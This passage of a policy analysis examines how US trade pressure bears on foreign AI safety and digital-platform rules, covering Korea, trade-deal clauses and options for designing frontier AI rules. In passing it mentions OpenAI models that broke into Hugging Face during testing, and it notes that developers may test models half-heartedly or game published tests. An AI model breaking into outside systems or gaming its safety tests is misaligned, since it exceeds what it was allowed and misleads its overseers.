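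The United States seems to have imposed no tariff over Coupang by early December. In August the Korean industry minister expected any Section 301 duties to stay within the trade deal's 15% ceiling (Lee 2026, *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role*). In October a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea said Washington saw the case as a test of how Korea treats successful American firms (Lee 2026, *Coupang issue becomes bellwether for Korea's treatment of US firms*). A Korean legislator, Min Byoung-dug, answered that the sanctions were for Coupang's conduct and unrelated to its American ties (Lee 2026, *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination*).

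*South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), from the think tank that also published the case against the DMA, reports that the KFTC's average penalty on American firms between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times its average for Korean firms. But fines for abuse of a dominant position made up 87% of the American total, and without them the ratio falls to three. Only large companies can abuse a dominant position, and a single 2016 fine on the chip designer Qualcomm came to about $854 million. The remaining gap could reflect bias, or it could arise because the American companies active in Korea are mostly big, while the Korean average includes many small firms.

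The privacy regulator applied a general data protection law, which had no size threshold and was not copied from an EU rule. A government could drop every DMA-style bill and still face a dispute like this one whenever it fines a large American company.

### Why the AI law escaped

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day the investors filed their petition. The Assembly had passed it in December 2024, and the tariff threats, the trade deal and the argument over platforms did not delay it.

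Washington probably gave South Korea's AI law so little attention mainly because the law would cost American firms little. The privacy regulator's fine on Coupang was more than 20,000 times the law's maximum fine, and officials expected the strictest safety duties to cover no model at first. The platform bills, by contrast, would have restricted the current business of Google and Apple.

The platform bills would also have helped Korean rivals such as Naver, a search and shopping company, which would have gained customers or better terms if Google and Apple had to change their conduct. A duty to assess a model's risks does not give Naver a comparable advantage. The platform bills resembled a European law that American companies had already spent years fighting, so their lobbyists had arguments ready.

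Explicit discrimination against foreign companies seems to have mattered less. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires foreign companies above certain sizes, but not Korean ones, to name a local representative, a mild form of explicit discrimination. The platform bills drew far more criticism, though they applied to Korean and foreign companies alike.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. The AI law had already passed when Trump took office, while the monopoly bill was still pending. In the disputes over digital services taxes, governments also more often gave up measures that were new or not yet law. Because the two Korean measures differed in cost, timing and effect on rivals, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

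American officials' complaints about Korean AI policy are mainly about public purchasing. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) summarises the additions to USTR's 2026 trade barriers report. USTR objected that in May 2025 the science ministry accepted bids only from Korean companies for advanced AI chips and cloud services. It also objected to security rules that may require separate networks for public data, and to a requirement that public bodies use Korean encryption methods. None of the complaints in that summary concerns the safety duties.

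### What the new trade agreements forbid

The Trump administration has also tried to limit foreign digital rules by treaty. By August 2026 it had concluded Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with ten partners: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares the texts clause by clause.

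| What the partner promised | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Not to discriminate against American digital services or products | All ten (Bangladesh: products only) |
| Not to demand source code or other technology as a condition of doing business | All ten |
| To accept American standards or testing for goods, in varying degrees | Most |
| Not to adopt digital competition rules that restrict American commerce "unreasonably or unjustifiably" | Cambodia |
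| To consult or inform Washington before signing certain new digital trade agreements | Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| To accept that the United States may end the deal if the partner signs certain digital trade agreements | Bangladesh, Guatemala, Taiwan |

The clauses don't mention AI safety, but their wording is broad enough that they could apply to AI safety rules. Suppose Malaysia copied the AI Act's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. No Malaysian developer was above that threshold on Epoch AI's 2025 list, so every covered company would be foreign and most would be American. The US government could call that discrimination against American digital services. Malaysia could answer that the same duties apply to Chinese and French developers above the threshold.

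The outcome would depend on what "discriminate" means. In the clause on digital taxes, Malaysia promised not to discriminate "in law or in fact", which covers de facto discrimination. The clause on digital services lacks those words. A lawyer for Malaysia could argue that the negotiators left them out on purpose, and a lawyer for the United States could reply that trade law normally treats unequal effects as discrimination. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, points out that none of the texts explains whether effect or intent counts, or how to weigh a legitimate purpose. A footnote in the agreement with Malaysia affirms its right to regulate in the public interest, but the other agreements have no such footnote.

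Either government can judge for itself, without a neutral tribunal, that the other has broken the agreement, and can then act under its own law after consultations "when practicable". In practice, Washington's judgment would matter more, because US tariffs would hurt Malaysia far more than Malaysian tariffs would hurt the United States.

The ban on forced technology transfer is a more specific obstacle. Malaysia may not make American companies "transfer or provide access to" a technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Duties to test a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident seem to be allowed, since the developer keeps its technology. A licensing system that required developers to hand over model weights before release would probably violate the ban.

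An exception lets regulators demand source code, or an algorithm written in it, for a specific investigation or examination. Model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, probably do not count as source code. A regulator might therefore be able to demand the program that runs a model but not the weights, which would be much more useful for a safety test. Malaysia may also require changes to source code to make software comply with its laws, so it could probably order a developer to fix a dangerous fault.

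This problem predates Trump's second term. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) warned that source-code clauses were already common in trade agreements, although nobody yet knew how much disclosure an effective AI audit would need. The EU uses these clauses too. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that restricted access to source code, with no duty to preserve a system's logs, will leave regulators with few tools. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports that, according to internal Commission documents, a digital trade agreement led EU officials to limit how much source code authorities and outside auditors could see under the AI Act.

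The clauses on testing apply to goods, including products that contain AI, but probably not to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. Indonesia's agreement of February 2026 requires it to accept authorisation by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American medical device meets Indonesian requirements. If Indonesia adopted its own safety checks for AI in medical devices, American devices with that authorisation could be sold there without passing them.

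The limits on new digital agreements could also obstruct copying by slowing governments that want to adopt common AI rules with the EU or China. Indonesia offers an early test. *Indonesia targets ASEAN digital market to boost MSME opportunities* (Antara News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the country was trying to speed up ratification of a digital economy agreement among Southeast Asian countries. Indonesia must "communicate" with Washington first only if an agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", which an agreement among neighbours seems unlikely to do unless it contains terms Washington dislikes.

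It is unclear how much force any of these promises has. Each agreement takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes the Malaysian agreement as legally binding, but Malaysia's digital minister told legislators that it was non-binding and that a duty to consult was not a duty to obey (Newswav's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty*).

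The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that made partners sign trade agreements with the United States, one day after Indonesia signed its own. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the technology clauses will outlast the tariffs. Section 301 partly supports this view because it generally requires the US Trade Representative to act against breaches of trade agreements. If the statute covers these agreements, signing one made US retaliation more likely in any later dispute over the partner's digital rules.

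### Britain, Japan and Brazil

South Korea's experience isn't typical of countries that have considered laws like the DMA. Britain and Japan passed theirs in 2024, before Trump's second term, and kept them. Brazil's government proposed one when the country was already under American tariffs.

| | DMA-style law | AI law | Evidence of American influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Monopoly bill postponed in July 2025; fairness bill introduced again that December | In force since January 2026; very low fines | Strong for the monopoly bill, none found for AI |
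| Britain | In force since January 2025 | Promised in 2024, not introduced by early 2026 | Press reports on the AI delay |
| Japan | Fully in force since December 2025 | In force since 2025, without penalties | Little |
| Brazil | Bill introduced in September 2025, still pending | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, awaiting the lower house in early 2026 | Tariffs and a Section 301 case, but the platform bill went ahead |

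Under Britain's law, the competition regulator writes separate rules for each company and must consider arguments that the company's conduct benefits consumers. It has designated Google's search service and Google's and Apple's mobile platforms. It has since enforced the law gently, and in early 2026 it accepted commitments from the two companies on their app stores instead of imposing binding requirements. The government had already told its regulators to put economic growth first, and in January 2025 it had replaced the competition regulator's chair with a former Amazon executive, so the gentle enforcement may not be a response to Washington.

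American influence on British AI policy is better documented. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, which opposed such rules. That month Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. But ministers also wanted to attract AI investment, and a fight over whether developers could train on copyrighted work was taking up much of Parliament's attention. The United States does not seem to have mentioned the bill in any tariff threat.

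Japan's platform law covers only smartphone software, and in practice only Apple and Google. USTR lists it as a trade barrier, but Japan put it into full effect three months after completing its trade deal with Washington. Japan's AI law, by contrast, contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. In early 2024, a working group in the ruling party proposed binding duties and penalties for the largest models. The government chose a milder law mainly because it worried that Japan was behind other rich countries in using and investing in AI. Officials were already moving toward a milder law before Trump won his second election.

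Brazil is the clearest case of a government that didn't yield. In July 2025 USTR opened its Section 301 case, and in August Trump raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, largely over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government sent Congress its digital markets bill that September. In early 2026 legislators voted to fast-track the bill, according to Broadbent and colleagues, who describe it as a middle way between the DMA and the British law. Lula gained in the polls when he defied Trump, which probably made the bill easier to propose.

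Brazil's AI bill moved more slowly, but the reasons seem to be domestic. The Senate had already weakened it in 2024 by removing social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems after technology companies and conservative senators objected. The lower house then put off its vote as members argued over copyright and the cost to Brazilian companies.

### Domestic reasons to wait

American pressure has been strongest against platform laws, but the laws that governments have softened or postponed are mostly AI laws. By St. Louis's count, USTR listed nine digital competition measures as barriers in 2026, of which four were laws in force (in the EU, Britain, Japan and Turkey) and five were proposals. Britain, Japan and Brazil all have weak AI laws or none, and no American tariff threat against any of the three appears to have concerned AI safety. If tariffs were the main obstacle to copying,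 we would expect governments to have softened or postponed platform laws more than AI laws.

Governments have other reasons to hesitate before copying the EU's AI rules. They hope to attract data centres and developers, and most have no domestic company that trains the most capable models, so a law like the AI Act would give their regulators very little to supervise. The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk systems, so a government that planned to copy them has little reason to hurry before they apply in Europe.

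A government that depends heavily on trade with the United States can still adopt EU-style AI rules, as Vietnam did. Vietnam sends about a third of its exports to the United States, and it was negotiating a trade agreement with Washington when its National Assembly passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does. Its example is less informative about whether such governments would adopt duties for the most capable models, the duties that fall mainly on American companies.

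Outside the EU, the closest equivalents to those duties are in South Korea, California and New York. Washington can't put tariffs on US states, and the Korean duties are too mild to be worth a dispute. No country outside the EU has yet adopted strict, well-enforced duties for the most capable models, so nobody knows whether such a law would draw a tariff threat. The new trade agreements may keep some governments from trying, but that would be hard to detect because there is no record of a bill that officials never draft. Malaysia, which has been working on its own AI law, could be one of the first countries to learn how broadly Washington interprets the digital clauses.

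## How rules could be written to provoke less retaliation

A government that wants safety duties for the most capable AI models has to decide what triggers them, whose tests to accept, how large the fines can be, which other governments to act with and which other policies to include. Each decision relates to a different American complaint, and nearly every way of addressing a complaint gives up some safety.

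### Triggers based on tested capability

Under a capability trigger, a regulator lists dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and sets a score on tests of each. The extra duties apply to any model that reaches the score, regardless of its training compute or its developer's revenue. This answers the complaint that lawmakers picked a number that happens to divide firms by nationality, because the regulator can explain what harm the score represents. A capability trigger would also cover efficient models such as DeepSeek's V3, which fell below the EU's compute threshold.

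Covering models above a fixed capability score, rather than those that match the best models of the day, wouldn't at first make the list of covered developers less American. But Chinese developers would join the list some months after the Americans, and European ones later, whereas a rule tied to the best models would keep covering American companies for as long as they lead. The fixed score is also easier to defend as a safety rule, since a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better model appears.

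The main safety drawback of basing duties on test scores is delay. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can only test a model that exists. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a trigger that waited for release would have come too late. Developers can test before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, after the model reached the company's own threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. But OpenAI ran that check itself, and a developer that faces expensive duties above a certain score has a reason to test half-heartedly. Outside testing takes staff that the AI Office may not have.

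A regulator could use a compute threshold to decide who must take the tests and the test score to decide who is bound by the duties. South Korea's extra conditions and the EU's rebuttal procedure are already steps toward this approach.

Washington has tried a capability trigger in the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026, so it could hardly call the method illegitimate. It could still object to a mandatory review, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, think companies that stay out of the American review may find it harder to win government contracts. Washington keeps its tests classified, which stops developers from training models to pass them. A government that wants to avoid charges of discrimination would have to publish more about its tests and accept some gaming of them.

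### Accepting another jurisdiction's tests or code

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another jurisdiction's tests or compliance as meeting its own rule, so developers don't pay for the same work twice. ICLE wants the EU to accept American assessments this way. In the best-known proposal for AI, an American company instead asked an American state to accept a European document.

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief of global affairs wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and asked that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code of practice or a similar framework (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Under the proposal, a safety agreement with a federal agency would also count, such as one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates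 models for the US government. Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that a state can't do testing that needs classified information.

The obvious weakness is that a developer could have signed an agreement with CAISI without publishing a safety framework or reporting any incidents, which were the main things California wanted. These agreements, as the letter describes them, concern tests of abilities that matter for national security. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay on Substack, nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to pick the lightest set of rules.

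California's SB 53 rarely accepts compliance with another government's rules in place of its own. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a state office may designate federal standards that developers can follow instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting and only if they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that chooses a federal standard and then breaks it also breaks state law. If the federal standard weakens, the office must withdraw its recognition. The law has no such provision for foreign rules, so signing the EU code does not count toward compliance.

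Those conditions limit the loss of safety, and they would be just as useful in Europe. If the EU accepted compliance with SB 53 as enough, it would be relying on a law that has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they promise, as *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out. CAISI's tests would be a better basis. According to the newsletter AI Central, the agency had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Commission can't rely on results it isn't allowed to read, and WTO rules would oblige it to give China and others a fair chance to negotiate a similar arrangement.

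Experience with other products suggests that mutual recognition takes a long time to build. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to accept each other's testing of telecommunications equipment, and that part of the agreement worked. The same agreement's chapter on drug factory inspections didn't take effect until 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration didn't finish assessing the inspectors of every member state until 2019.

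Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, makes the more modest proposal that regulators agree only on what an evaluation report must contain, including the model version, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities and which hazards they covered. An official in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a report written for the AI Office and decide whether it was good enough. This would sacrifice almost no safety, since every regulator would keep its own standard. The United States already belongs to the network of government AI institutes that Christoph wants to coordinate the work.

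Recognition addresses a complaint about duplicated costs, but even by ICLE's estimate those costs are tiny for the largest companies. They probably matter more to smaller American developers, which have not led the campaign against European rules.

### Fines tied to local revenue

The EU could address the American objection to fines based on worldwide turnover by basing the maximum fine on EU revenue, or only on EU revenue from the product at fault.

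Suppose a company earns €300 billion a year worldwide, €60 billion of it in the EU, including €3 billion from AI models. The AI Act caps fines on model developers at 3% of worldwide revenue.

| Basis for the cap | Revenue | Maximum fine at 3% | Rate needed for a €9bn maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €300bn | €9bn | 3% |
| EU revenue | €60bn | €1.8bn | 15% |
| EU revenue from AI models | €3bn | €90m | 300% |

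Suppose the company could gain €1 billion worldwide by skipping safety tests and releasing a model a few months early. If it expects the maximum fine whenever the Commission catches it, then under the worldwide cap, skipping the tests is profitable only if the chance of detection is below about 11%. Under the EU cap, the threshold is about 56%. Under the cap on AI revenue, skipping the tests is profitable even if detection is certain.

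A European cap on fines suits the DMA better than it suits AI safety rules. Apple's gain from breaking the DMA is mostly European, so the cap roughly matches it, whereas a developer that skips tests on a model it sells worldwide gains everywhere. The AI Office's power to restrict a model's access to the EU market would still be a further deterrent.

The EU could keep the deterrent by raising the percentage, but European firms would then face higher maximum fines too. For example, a French developer with €300 million in revenue, €200 million of it in the EU, now faces a maximum fine of €15 million, the AI Act's fixed alternative for smaller companies. At 15% of EU revenue, the maximum would be €30 million. The EU could exempt smaller firms from the higher rate, but that would create another size threshold with mostly American companies above it.

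Japan's smartphone law sets fines at 20% of the company's Japanese sales of the product concerned, which is double the DMA's usual rate but applies to a much smaller base. California and South Korea set low fixed maximums that don't depend on sales.

Capping fines at 10% of a firm's EU revenue would address complaints about the size of the fines the EU could impose, but Trump would still have had the same fines to object to. Google's €890 million fine would fit under that cap as long as Google earned at least €8.9 billion a year in the EU, and it earns several times that. The DMA fines on Apple and Meta were smaller.

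### Thresholds that several states set together

If a dozen governments adopt the same threshold, no single government can have chosen it to spare a leading domestic firm. WTO rules also presume that a product rule based on an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The precedent is Pillar One, the OECD tax reform. The United States helped write its rules and accepted its size threshold in 2021, but rejected the whole deal in 2025 under a new president.

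On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The appeal doesn't specify the threshold or what states would do once they met.

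Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. France and Saudi Arabia were also missing, so none of the four countries with a developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had signed. American officials could easily see this as a group of customers writing rules for other countries' companies.

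France then gathered a group that included some of the developers. On 9 November the leaders of nine countries, among them France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed a text with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a shared public store of results in a standard format, which is close to what Christoph had proposed. Companies commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and the word "recognized" could allow one country to accept another's standards.

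The US government didn't sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. Agreement among many governments usually requires such weak terms. A slow treaty would have a further problem in AI, because training compute soon outgrows any fixed threshold. A standing institution could update the threshold faster than a treaty conference could.

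Acting together may also protect governments less than they hope. USTR targeted many governments at once in both its 2020 digital tax cases and its 2026 forced-labour cases. Pillar One offered Washington a part in writing the rules, which the 2026 initiatives don't yet do.

### Keeping safety apart from other policies

American critics often describe European digital rules as a way to take money or technology from American firms. *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (Atkinson and Aka, 2025), written for ITIF, calls such measures "non-tariff attacks" and "revenue extraction tools". A government can weaken that argument by giving AI safety its own law and staff, keeping taxes on the companies it inspects out of the safety scheme, and not making compliance a reason to buy from local suppliers.

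The EU only partly separates AI enforcement from its other economic policies, because the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also runs trade talks, enforces the Digital Markets Act and promotes European technology. In a report on AI in the public sector, the Commission warned that dependence on foreign AI means "a shift in decision-making power to entities beyond the EU's borders", according to the law firm King & Spalding. The report also lists closer alignment with EU rules as a benefit of reducing that dependence. The US Trade Representative could quote this as evidence that the EU sees its AI rules as a reason to buy European.

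Separation also reduces safety somewhat. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the online content law that American officials attack most. Uuk reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the officials enforcing that law connect their risk assessments with those of the AI Office. This makes sense for safety, since a developer's documents about its model could help officials judge the chatbot built on it, but it would also draw the AI Office into a dispute about censorship. A strict separation would also rule out the use of public purchasing, and Christoph counts the EU's procurement budgets among its sources of influence over developers.

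Britain has the clearest version of separation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release but can't fine anyone, and Washington doesn't seem to have complained about it in trade talks. This is weak evidence that separation reduces retaliation, because the tests are voluntary. South Korea passed its AI law separately from its platform bills, and the law drew almost none of the anger that the bills did, but it was also far cheaper for American firms.

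### When the objection is to any foreign rule

All five choices are based on the assumption that the complaint is about how a rule works, but much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Google's competition fine in 2025 and South Korea's privacy case against Coupang were both called unfair, although the laws behind them had no size threshold. In the forced-labour cases, doing what USTR asked lowered the duty only slightly.

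A government that considers foreign regulation of its leading firms illegitimate in principle will object to any draft. According to Uuk, Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", so proof that a threshold tracks those risks would not matter to him. On this view, a foreign government that weakens its rule to please Washington makes the rule less protective without getting anything in return.

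Some American officials would probably object to any rule that falls mainly on American firms, but others may be influenced by how it is written. The Office of the US Trade Representative has to write findings and take public comments, and it has less evidence to cite if a rule has no threshold that seems chosen to catch foreign firms. American officials have also said much less about the EU's AI Act than about its Digital Markets Act, which suggests they don't object equally to every rule. But the difference may be due more to compliance costs than to drafting, and a government can't lower those costs without requiring less of firms.

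### Whether design has ever prevented retaliation

The best case is the 2021 truce over digital taxes, in which the United States dropped its duties in return for the promise of a later credit and eventual repeal of the taxes. The truce shows that changing a measure's terms can satisfy the United States, but only when it wants the agreement those terms lead to.

Broadbent and colleagues use Japan's smartphone law as the model for a DMA they would accept. That law covers a single industry, requires some finding of market power instead of mechanically applying revenue and user thresholds, allows exceptions for privacy and security, and bases fines on Japanese revenue. Although it applies only to Apple and Google, Broadbent and colleagues don't call it de jure discrimination, so covering only American firms does not by itself make a law unacceptable to them.

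The AI Act does moderately well by that standard. Its model rules cover one industry, and a developer can argue that its model is not dangerous. The Act fails on fines, which are based on worldwide turnover, and its compute threshold is as mechanical as the DMA's user count, though a capability test could replace the compute threshold.

But passing the test may not help much. USTR lists Japan's law as a trade barrier, and the same ITIF paper's conclusion lists Japan among the countries whose frameworks may constrain American technological leadership. Japan has faced no tariff over its law, but neither has Britain, and the EU had not faced a formal one over the DMA by early December 2026. Without a case in which a worse-designed law drew a tariff, nobody can tell whether Japan's drafting helped it avoid one.

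A draft EU law on space services offers a more direct test, because the complaint was about a size threshold. The draft put extra duties on "giga-constellations" of more than 1,000 satellites. SpaceX's Starlink is many times larger than that, while the largest European network, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has only about 650. Broadbent and colleagues cite USTR as saying that the EU removed these provisions from the draft in December 2025. They welcome the change and suggest that Europe may listen more readily to American objections before a law passes than after. They still object to other parts of the draft, including a registration process that is harder for foreign operators. Because the EU dropped the duties rather than changing the threshold, it is unknown whether a better threshold would have been enough.
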